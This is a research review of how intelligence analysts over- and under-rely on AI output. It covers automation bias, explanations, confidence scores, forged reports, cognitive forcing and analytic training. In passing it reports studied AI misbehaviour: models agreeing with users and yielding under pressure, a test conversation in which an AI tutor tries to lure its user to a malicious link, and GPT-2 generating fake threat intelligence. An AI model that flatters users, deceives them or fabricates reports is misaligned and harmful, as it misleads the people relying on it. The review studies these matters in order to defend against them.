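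The curve shows how readily people changed their minds, but not how often the AI misled them, because it counts switches to right and wrong advice the same. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested system. The top of the scale is also based on few people, since only 25 of more than 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

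Another result bears more directly on overreliance. Among people who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted how often a changed answer went from wrong to right rather than from right to wrong. About half the changes were improvements among those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that people who know more about AI are better at choosing when to follow it, which is a stronger reason to value such knowledge than the shape of the curve.

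In 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for practice scores and other differences. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

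The cadets changed their answers more often when their teammate was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when the teammate was described as untested (4.6 per cent), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Considering how well a teammate has been tested is sensible, although in this experiment the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

The cadets had much more AI background than the public, but they also took the survey three years later, when chatbots were far more familiar. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". An all-source analyst's work is even less like the survey task, because an analyst judging a foreign leader's intentions has no equivalent of a guide to wing shapes.

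### Why people go along with a wrong answer

The classic account is a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency and bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks shifts attention from the one a machine handles well to the others, and so misses the machine's occasional failures. Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

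A person can make an error of commission by acting on wrong output, or an error of omission by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An analyst who copies a false sentence from a summary makes an error of commission. An error of omission happens when a filter has worked well for months, so the analyst stops opening the reports it leaves out and misses one that matters. The aircraft and tutoring experiments measured only errors of commission. Much less is known about omissions, which are the greater worry for an agency whose job includes warning of attacks.

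A more reliable system can make inattention worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* quotes a 2016 review of medical and other research by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An organisation can also build inattention into its procedures. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. The automated system made an error, and established practice favoured its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defence incidents alongside crashes involving Tesla's autopilot and failures in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and concludes that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

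**Anchoring** affects even people who are paying attention. They start from the AI's answer and adjust too little. Suppose an analyst reading the reports alone would have put the chance of a coup at 20 per cent. The AI's estimate is 60 per cent, which the analyst thinks is too high, so she writes 45 per cent. She feels independent because she rejected the AI's figure, but she has moved more than halfway towards it.

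An early answer also steers the search for evidence, so checking it gives little protection if the analyst takes the search terms from the answer itself. An analyst who has just read that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges will probably search for reports about centrifuges, and will find some. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites earlier work which found that searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate them as true.

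People also treat **fluent writing** as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with human authors, because an officer who writes precisely about centrifuge rotors has usually studied them. But a language model can write just as precisely about something it has invented. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models state fabrications as confidently as facts, often with citations, and that people read a statement without qualifiers as a sign of certainty. Models also tend to agree with their users, so a wrong answer is especially hard to spot when it matches what an office already believes.

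In the tutoring experiment, adding a fluent written explanation to GPT-4's verdict made people more inclined to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. When the AI was wrong, the error rate rose from 66 to 75 per cent for tutors and from 76 to 80 per cent for lay people. When it was right, the error rate fell from 21 to 16 per cent for tutors and from 13 to 12 per cent for lay people. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and each judgement took nearly twice as long as with the verdict alone. Marking the relevant words in the tutor's response, without a written argument, had no significant effect on either kind of error.

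A chatbot's tone can also affect whether people accept its wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. People agreed more often with the friendly version when it was wrong. Agencies are unlikely to give analysts an assistant that uses emojis, but the finding is another reason not to give one a charming persona.

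**Time pressure** leaves people with less capacity to notice an error or work out their own answer. These experiments provide modest direct evidence of its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. Taking advice is reasonable when the deciding feature is hidden, however much time people have. Chen and colleagues set no deadline and say they do not know whether busy teachers would skip the AI's explanations.

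Even without a deadline, **checking takes time**. Suppose it takes ten minutes to compare an AI summary with the original report. If one summary in five contains an error, an analyst who checks them all finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If one in 50 does, finding each error takes 500 minutes, more than a working day. As the assistant improves, each check looks like a worse use of time, even though one of the remaining errors could be important.

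Yazan and colleagues tested how people behave when checking is easy. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, and a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Participants still relied too much on the chatbot. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none, so neither group focused on the answers most likely to be wrong.

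Consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searching did not, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions with confusing or contradictory search results. One question was which global investment firm had recently committed five billion dollars to a fund for India. The right answer was that none had, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer named BlackRock. Several real investments matched part of the description, so a quick search would find what looked like confirmation. The AI search in the German poison-gas exercise was similarly weak on questions whose answer was "none".

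The study may understate how often people accept a chatbot's answers without thought. To remove careless participants, the researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. Some of those people were probably not trying, but others may have been relying on the chatbot without thinking, which is the behavior the study set out to measure.

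### What colleagues do with the system

Interviews with intelligence professionals capture the influence of colleagues, which short experiments with strangers leave out. In *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022), Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper asked people in the field to describe specific occasions when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. The interviewees most often cited how well the system performed and whether they could understand its output. Most incidents involved more than one factor, so a system with a good record could still lose an analyst's trust for another reason.

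The interviewees' trust in the system also changed with how other people dealt with it, including its developers and the people who used its output. Analysts who had helped develop a system related to it differently from those who simply received it. In a separate paper, *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dorton argued that researchers should stop treating trust as something between one user and one machine, because watching how others use a system affects trust in addition to any recommendation they give.

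Learning from colleagues about an AI assistant makes sense when they know something about its accuracy. If a respected specialist checked 50 of its summaries and found two errors, that is useful evidence for other analysts. Seeing that everyone in the office uses the assistant is much weaker evidence, because each colleague may also be relying on the fact that others use it. Curveball's reports posed a similar danger.

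These studies record what people remember about their trust and do not measure how often they accepted wrong answers. The interviews also took place before chatbots became common at work, so they are better evidence about how trust spreads through an office than about how much analysts trust today's systems.

### Rejecting right answers

Concern about overreliance can obscure the opposite error, rejecting correct output. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

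The tutoring experiment shows how the two errors compare when an AI is right most of the time. In each set of 20 responses, the AI was right on 16 and wrong on four. Multiplying by the error rates gives the average number of mistakes:

| | Tutors, unaided | Tutors with AI verdict | Lay people, unaided | Lay people with AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes where the AI was wrong (4 items) | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
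| Mistakes where the AI was right (16 items) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| All mistakes | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When the tutors had the AI's help, more of their mistakes came from rejecting its correct verdicts than from accepting its wrong ones. The lay people accepted wrong verdicts at a higher rate but gained more from the AI overall, because they deferred to it on the 16 items where it was right. Anyone who copied the AI on every item would have made four mistakes. An agency that judged its analysts only by how often they accepted wrong output would rank the tutors above the lay people, even though the tutors' answers were worse.

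*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that underreliance was far more common than overreliance in the aircraft task, with cadets rejecting right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. Those figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds. The paper's percentages are based on 516 rounds, which is nearly all of these. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, and to count the unchanged answer as a rejection. There must have been many such rounds, since the cadets were right in 77 per cent of their practice rounds. Some of the underreliance may be real, but we cannot tell how much from these percentages.

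People have understandable reasons to reject good advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers on an AI's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. Confidence based on a real track record is a good reason to keep an answer, but confidence without that basis is a problem, as with the CIA's certainty about the aluminium tubes.

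People also learn to ignore a system that gives many false alarms. In the earlier example of a filter for reports on a planned attack, only nine of about 1,009 alerts mattered. An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but miss the attack.

Blame may also lead analysts to reject correct AI output. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An analyst who publishes an AI's false claim has made a visible mistake under their own name, but dismissing a correct warning from the AI may leave no trace unless somebody later looks through the logs. If an agency penalises only the first mistake, its analysts have a reason to dismiss warnings that may be correct.

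### Forged reports

In all these experiments, the AI's errors are accidental. Intelligence analysts also face adversaries who plant false material, and an assistant that accurately summarises a forged report will repeat its false claims. The usual check of tracing a claim to its source document will not expose the forgery, because the document supports the claim.

The July 2026 review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* uses one small test to question whether human reviewers would notice wrong AI output. The test comes from *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues. They trained GPT-2, an early language model that is very weak by today's standards, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the opening sentences of real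 texts to continue. One result described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, as Russian.

Ten cybersecurity professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each read 28 real and 28 fake texts and marked them true or false. Nobody saw both the real and the fake version of the same text. The combined results were:

| | Marked true | Marked false |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 206 | 74 |
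| Fake texts | 220 | 60 |

The experts accepted 79 per cent of the fake texts and 74 per cent of the real ones. They mostly assumed that what they read was true and could not tell the two apart. They got 266 of 560 judgements right, or 47.5 per cent, slightly worse than chance. (The paper gives an accuracy of 36.8 per cent in one place, which does not match its own counts.) With only ten experts, the gap between the two acceptance rates is too small to suggest that the fakes were more convincing than the real texts.

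They were also not allowed to look anything up. A search for APT41 would have exposed the error about its nationality in seconds. The test therefore shows that experts cannot recognise a forgery from its style, but it is weak evidence of what they would catch in ordinary work. The review goes too far in treating the result as a sign that expert review is ineffective against planted material. The result matters most where analysts do not search, such as when skimming hundreds of items or reading an AI's summary of them. Language models have also improved greatly since GPT-2, so style is unlikely to have become a better guide.

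Some of the sources that open-source analysts use already contain misinformation. The review cites a study that examined 1.96 million posts from 48 professional open-source and threat intelligence communities on Twitter and classified about 9 per cent of the content as misinformation. An assistant that collects posts from such communities without filtering them will also collect the false ones, several of which may repeat one another.

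Agencies and researchers usually answer such worries by promising that a person will check the AI's work. The review calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated" component of responsible AI in this field. None of the papers it covers on AI agents for open-source intelligence tested whether human reviewers catch the agents' errors, or tested the agents against planted material. A useful experiment would hide a few forgeries among many real reports, let analysts search as they normally do, and compare those who read the reports themselves with those who start from an AI's summary.

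## Which ways of working reduce overreliance?

Agencies can change which parts of an AI's work analysts see, when they see them and what they must do before using them. The best-supported change is to show people the evidence an AI has found but withhold its verdict. In one large experiment, this made people more accurate when the AI was right and did not measurably reduce their accuracy when it was wrong. But the participants were members of the public checking facts, and the benefit disappeared once they had practised.

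### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1 per cent for the average unaided person. It did much worse on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. There it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. An agency would most want a person to check cases like these, so the researchers used them to compare different forms of help. One group worked unaided, and nine others each saw a different selection of the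 fact-checker's work. The groups averaged 72 people. The main results, compared with the unaided group, were:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | higher | lower |
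| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | higher | lower |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

With the quotations, accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0 per cent with the quotations and 61.5 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86 per cent when the AI was right, but they did so much worse when it was wrong that they were no more accurate overall. The quotations were the only form of help that raised overall accuracy on these difficult sentences.

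A quotation leaves people to reach their own conclusion, and the quotation may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. According to the table, showing only the AI's verdict also lowered people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, though not by a statistically significant amount.

Jain and colleagues then used the AI's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of people with quotations where it was not. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 89.3 per cent when the people had no help. Practice may explain part of that gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

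Practice changed the results in a later round with the same pool of people. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen to 82.7 per cent, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence score, now made people less accurate than working without help. This round is more relevant to an agency because analysts do their work every day. It suggests that experienced analysts benefit less from an assistant's evidence and are more likely to be misled by its opinions, although a few hours of fact-checking is very different from a career in analysis.

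### Two answers, or smaller questions

An assistant could instead offer more than one answer for people to compare. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) on a range of questions, including ones about graduate-level science, long stories and whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The participants were experienced online fact-checkers but not specialists in the subjects.

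The comparison used 122 questions on which the model was unsure, and it got 76 of them wrong. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For another, the model split the question into parts and asked people for help with the parts it found hard. People in the unaided group could still search the web. The percentages of right answers were:

| | Unaided | Two AI answers | Question split into parts |
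|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, and found that people adopted a suggestion 61 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong. But those people did no worse than the unaided group, so although the display did not protect them from the AI's errors, it did not clearly add any. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain, with a p-value of about 0.09 by a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

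Suggestions helped most when people could check them quickly, such as when they pointed to one event in a long story. They did more harm on tedious questions, where people used them as a shortcut. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. If an assistant lists its top-ranked explanation first, adding an alternative below it may therefore help little.

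Splitting the question showed no such asymmetry, but it brought no significant gain in either row, so it is not a solution to overreliance. The paper suggests that people relied on the AI less because they did not see its answers. This is doubtful, since the paper also describes a screen that showed the AI's proposed answer to each part of the question. The model then wrote the final answer, so the scores are a poor measure of what people would have accepted.

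Splitting a problem into separate questions seemed to help when the answer required a chain of facts, with accuracy of 55 per cent against 45 per cent unaided, but every answer on deception was wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click on a malicious link. The model split the problem into ten questions about gardening, the lesson's subject, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

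The number of deception questions was small, but the failure is easy to imagine in intelligence work. An AI that breaks a defector's story into smaller questions might check every date and place but never examine why he came forward. Analysts would be safer writing the smaller questions themselves and giving the AI those that require looking something up.

### Commit or check before accepting

Cognitive forcing means making people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's output, for example by writing down their own answer first or identifying a weakness in the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. In medicine, a doctor may have to name a second possible diagnosis before settling on the first.

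The best-known test with AI, a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, found that forcing people to think reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite it to support asking people for a decision before showing them the AI's. The most effective ways of forcing people to think were also among those they found most frustrating. This matters to an agency because analysts can click through a step they resent.

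A more recent experiment applied the idea to plans, the lists of steps that many AI systems show before they carry out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Each came with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through one of four procedures, rated it again and described any problems they saw:

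- 60 people clicked a button to continue (the control group).
- 45 identified an assumption behind at least one step of the plan.
- 50 chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- 59 did both exercises.

The researchers defined overreliance as accepting, in one's comments, a plan with a planted error. The rate was lowest among people who looked for assumptions and highest among those who considered a failed step, and the difference between these groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked a button. The paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than this comparison allows.

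A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. People also did better on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, the opposite of the raw scores. The researchers may have coded right and wrong judgements in reverse, in which case people who looked for assumptions would have done better than the control group. Until somebody settles this, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise is better than none.

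Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, although people found looking for assumptions less demanding than doing both exercises. They rated doing both as the most helpful, but it did not significantly improve their detection of errors. An agency that chose a procedure by asking analysts which they liked could easily pick the wrong one.

In interviews with 12 other people, one participant skimmed an AI draft and did not know where to begin checking it. When asked to name an assumption in the draft, the participant noticed that the AI had relied on information that was not in the documents. Analysts should look for assumptions in any AI draft, because a language model can fill a gap in the reporting without flagging it.

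Making analysts write down an estimate first may lead them to look for reasons to keep it, as some people in the small forecasting pilot described earlier seem to have done. It makes sense to have them look for evidence against the estimate next.

Some habits may reveal overreliance as it happens. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged 77 people as they answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a chatbot that researchers had seeded with plausible falsehoods. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, skipped reading the task properly and accepted false statements even after hesitating. Those who relied on it less made sure they understood the task first. Careful people may be better both at reading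 the task and at avoiding overreliance, so the study does not prove that changing the habit would change the result. But an agency could ask analysts to attach a source to each claim in any paragraph they paste from an AI, and measure whether they catch more errors.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation is useful when it makes an answer quicker to check. For example, a reader can confirm in a minute that "Page 3 of the Energy Department's report gives the rocket's diameter as 81 millimetres". "The alloy and precision strongly suggest a nuclear purpose" encourages the reader to agree but gives them little to look up. The tutors in the previous section agreed more with an AI that explained its answers, whether the answers were right or wrong, and Jain and colleagues saw the same when they added reasoning to a verdict.

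Software can also explain what it did, rather than why its answer is right. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) argued that analysts need to inspect and verify the process behind an output. Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong (2023), in *The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning*, tested this with ten working analysts from the British police, National Crime Agency, armed forces and prison service. The analysts had to work out who owned a phone that had sent the message "I'll buy the gun". They all queried a search system called Pan, and five of them could also read about the purpose and limits of each type of search.

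A system's limits are easy to misunderstand. For example, when an analyst asked which vehicles were "connected" to a suspect, Pan searched for the shortest chain of links, up to three steps long. An analyst who did not know about the three-step limit could take an empty result as proof that no connection existed.

Analysts who could read the descriptions misunderstood the system less often (p = 0.005) and had fewer pauses of over three minutes between questions (p = 0.009). They did not understand the case significantly better, and all ten reached a plausible answer. The paper concludes that transparency improved the analysts' reasoning, but its measurements mainly show that they worked faster and knew their tool better. The experiment included no planted false output, so it cannot show whether the descriptions reduce overreliance. It is still one of the few experiments of any kind with serving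 analysts.

British advice has favoured this sort of openness for some years. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, published a study of what analysts need from machine learning. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the study recommended involving analysts in design and testing, and fitting explanations to the reader's expertise, since a data scientist and an analyst need different ones. A foreword to *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (2024), from the institute's security centre, CETaS, said that questions of source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources.

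Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, published the government's current guide, *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, in 2023. It tells teams to ask where data came from and why somebody produced it. Crime figures, for instance, partly reflect which offences police officers choose to record. The guide also says analysts should compare an AI's answer with other sources, and warns that they will distrust a system that doesn't show how it reached its answer.

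The guide focuses more on expensive systems going unused than on analysts trusting AI too much. Greater trust is an improvement only if the output is reliable. Dstl also found laboratory experiments less helpful than it had hoped, and recommends testing systems in real work and asking users how well the systems perform. This is a good way to find out that a tool is slow or confusing, but a poor way to measure overreliance, because analysts cannot report errors they failed to notice. Field trials would need to include some questions with known answers, or some planted errors, to reveal those.

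Confidence scores work better for deciding what people should check than for persuading them. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's scores matched its accuracy fairly well, so the researchers could use them to choose which sentences people should check. Showing the same score beside a verdict led to overreliance.

Even the first use fails on some questions. Xu and colleagues measured how often the model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. The figure was about 80 per cent across a mixed set of questions, but about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on questions about deception. Those questions concerned deceptive AI assistants rather than forged reports or lying informants, but an agency should still test its AI's confidence on deceptive material before using it to decide which reports an analyst can skip.

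### AI as critic

Analysts can also ask an AI to criticise a judgement instead of supplying one. It might propose rival hypotheses, play devil's advocate or check a draft against the tradecraft standards. Proposals for this are common, but most tests measure how good the criticism is, not whether it improves a person's judgement.

*Before the Action* (2026) gives language models written instructions for techniques analysts use, including the analysis of competing hypotheses and devil's advocacy, and evaluates the hypotheses the models produce. A model that does well might still be of little use to an analyst who reads its hypotheses and keeps their original view.

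Tests with people are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues describe earlier work on CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that finds faults in AI output. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In their own experiment, one group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. Showing both avoided the harm of showing a single argument but also lost the benefit, possibly because people ignored both. They note that debates between AI systems have helped only where the debaters knew something the judge did not. If this holds for intelligence analysis, an AI devil's advocate that can search files the analyst has not read would be more useful than one that rearranges evidence the analyst already has.

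No published trial appears to have measured whether an AI tradecraft checker helps analysts catch faults in their drafts. Such a checker is probably more dependable at detecting that a sentence has no source than at judging whether a source is credible, which may require knowledge that is not in the draft.

An AI critic also has to hold its position when the analyst objects. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach the right conclusion from its ability to keep to it under pressure, and warns that choosing models for the first ability could mean losing the second. If an AI gives way after an analyst argues with it, this may show only that it yields to pressure. It would be safer for the analyst to give the model the evidence again in a new session, without saying which answer they prefer.

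Analysts can also check a conclusion by running several models on the same question. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents running on four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, received the same data and hypothesis. Each agent chose its own methods and then had to state whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. This design can reveal when a conclusion depends on the choice of methods, but it does not test whether seeing the agents disagree helps a human analyst.

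Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement because the models may make the same errors. Suppose three models are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together less than 1 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, for instance because they all read the same forged report, that rises to 20 per cent, and the second and third models add nothing. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the analyst a specific point to investigate.

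### One judgement, step by step

An invented case shows how analysts could combine these methods. On 1 December, a policymaker asks whether a foreign government will close its main border crossing before 1 March.

Before opening the assistant, the analyst writes down her own estimate. She puts the chance that the government will close the crossing at 30 per cent, because it did so in three of ten similar disputes. She also notes what would change her mind.

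**AI search.** She asks the assistant to quote evidence on both sides without giving a verdict. It finds six reports of preparations for a closure. Suppose each report is one and a half times as likely to appear when a closure is coming as when one is not. If she treated all six as independent, her estimate would rise to 83 per cent, or "very likely" on the official scale.

**Source check.** She opens the originals and finds that four of the six repeat one journalist's account of troops arriving at the crossing. The other two describe new barriers and a cancelled customs contract. She now has three independent pieces of evidence, so she lowers her estimate to 59 per cent.

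**AI challenge.** In a new session, she gives a different model the evidence without her estimate and asks for the strongest case that the crossing will stay open. It finds that troops arrived there in each of the last three winters and no closure followed. She confirms this in the original reports. The troops' arrival no longer helps her choose between the two outcomes, and her estimate from the remaining evidence is 49 per cent, or "roughly even chance".

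The analyst records the change in her estimate from 30 to 49 per cent, the two reports that caused it, the evidence she set aside and what each AI contributed. Her editor can then see how she reached the judgement.

The evidence for each step is uneven, and none of it comes from tests of overreliance in working analysts:

| Step | Evidence that it reduces overreliance |
|---|---|
| Own estimate | Some, from other kinds of decision; a risk of defending the first guess |
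| AI search without a verdict | The strongest, from Jain and colleagues, but no benefit for practised people |
| Source check | Indirect, from the habits of people who relied less on a chatbot |
| AI challenge | Little; opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed |
| Recorded revision | No direct test |

No one appears to have tested the whole sequence. It would take too long to use on every paragraph an analyst writes, so it is better suited to key judgements. An agency could shorten it if trials showed that a step made no difference.

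The record is worth keeping even without direct evidence, because it makes those trials possible. After 1 March, the agency can score both of the analyst's estimates. If the crossing closes, her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.26, and if it stays open, it worsens from 0.09 to 0.24. Several hundred such cases would show whether working with the AI made her first estimates better or worse, though a single case proves little.

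## Does training reduce overreliance?

A procedure for working with AI helps only if analysts follow it, so agencies also have to train people. In several experiments, training changed how people reason, sometimes for months. There is much weaker evidence that training helps people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and a course can easily make analysts more suspicious without making them more accurate.

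Long before chatbots, agencies were training analysts to guard against their own errors. Researchers have tested some of those courses, with mixed results.

### Half a day on competing hypotheses

Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix applied earlier to Iraq's aluminium tubes, is one of the few techniques that researchers have tested on working analysts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation into two groups. The organisation's own trainers taught one group the method in a half-day session, and the other group had its lesson after the experiment. The analysts had an average of 14 months' experience.

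Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics, such as the language spoken, was within it. With all the probabilities supplied, the researchers could work out the right answer by Bayes' rule:

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
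| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36 per cent) chose Conda, the right answer, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave a conclusion (33 per cent). Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The groups were small, and by a rough calculation the true effect could range from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 29, so the result does not prove that the training was useless. But the conditions favoured the method, because the analysts had recently learned it, were instructed to use it and faced a tidy problem with no unreliable sources.

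The course changed how the analysts worked. Of the trained analysts, 23 considered all the relevant evidence, compared with 17 of the untrained, and 15 tested how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with one. But only three trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained. Heuer's method has no step for base rates such as these, and they mattered a great deal in this task. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share gives the weight of the evidence alone, which is about 1.6 for Acanda and 1.5 for Conda. An analyst who ignored the shares would have found those two tribes about equally likely, although only one person in 20 is an Acanda.

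Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only five of the 25 judged the hypotheses solely by the evidence against them, as Heuer's rule requires. Nine of the 25 reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Some of the confusion may come from the teaching material. A handbook from Britain's Defence Intelligence gives a different procedure, in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores.

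In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) found that the training again failed to improve accuracy, this time in the probabilities the same analysts gave. Statistically correcting those probabilities and then combining several analysts' answers cut the error by 61 per cent. An agency deciding whether to pay for a course should compare it with these methods as well as with doing nothing.

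Other tests of the technique are no more encouraging. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour an explanation one already holds, only in people without professional experience of analysis. This was partly because the experienced participants had less bias to begin with. A British experiment tested the version that the Cabinet Office teaches, using a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons, and found no significant effect on confirmation bias. The matrix may still help an editor follow an analyst's reasoning, even if it doesn't make the analysis more accurate.

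### An hour on probability

Training in probability has a better record. The Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA sponsored between 2011 and 2015, randomly assigned volunteers to take or skip a course of no more than an hour. The course taught participants to start from how often similar events had happened, revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases.

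The volunteers then spent about nine months forecasting. They chose from 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The trained forecasters had better Brier scores every year:

| Year | Trained | Untrained | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
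| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

An improvement of 10 per cent would lower a score from 0.20 to 0.18. That is modest but good for an hour's teaching, and the trained forecasters were still ahead at the end of each season. In its last year, the project asked them which lessons they had used. The lesson associated with the most accurate forecasts was comparison with similar past events, which Heuer's method leaves out.

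The first-year trial also included a course on scenarios, in which people questioned their assumptions and considered best and worst cases. The course resembled the training that intelligence agencies already gave, and it improved scores by 11 per cent. The poor results for competing hypotheses therefore do not justify dismissing analytic training in general.

The forecasters were not a sample of analysts. Two-thirds had some graduate education, and the results exclude anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer. In some years the trained group also returned to each question more often, so part of the gain may reflect greater effort, which would still be useful to an agency as long as it continued.

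### Games and videos

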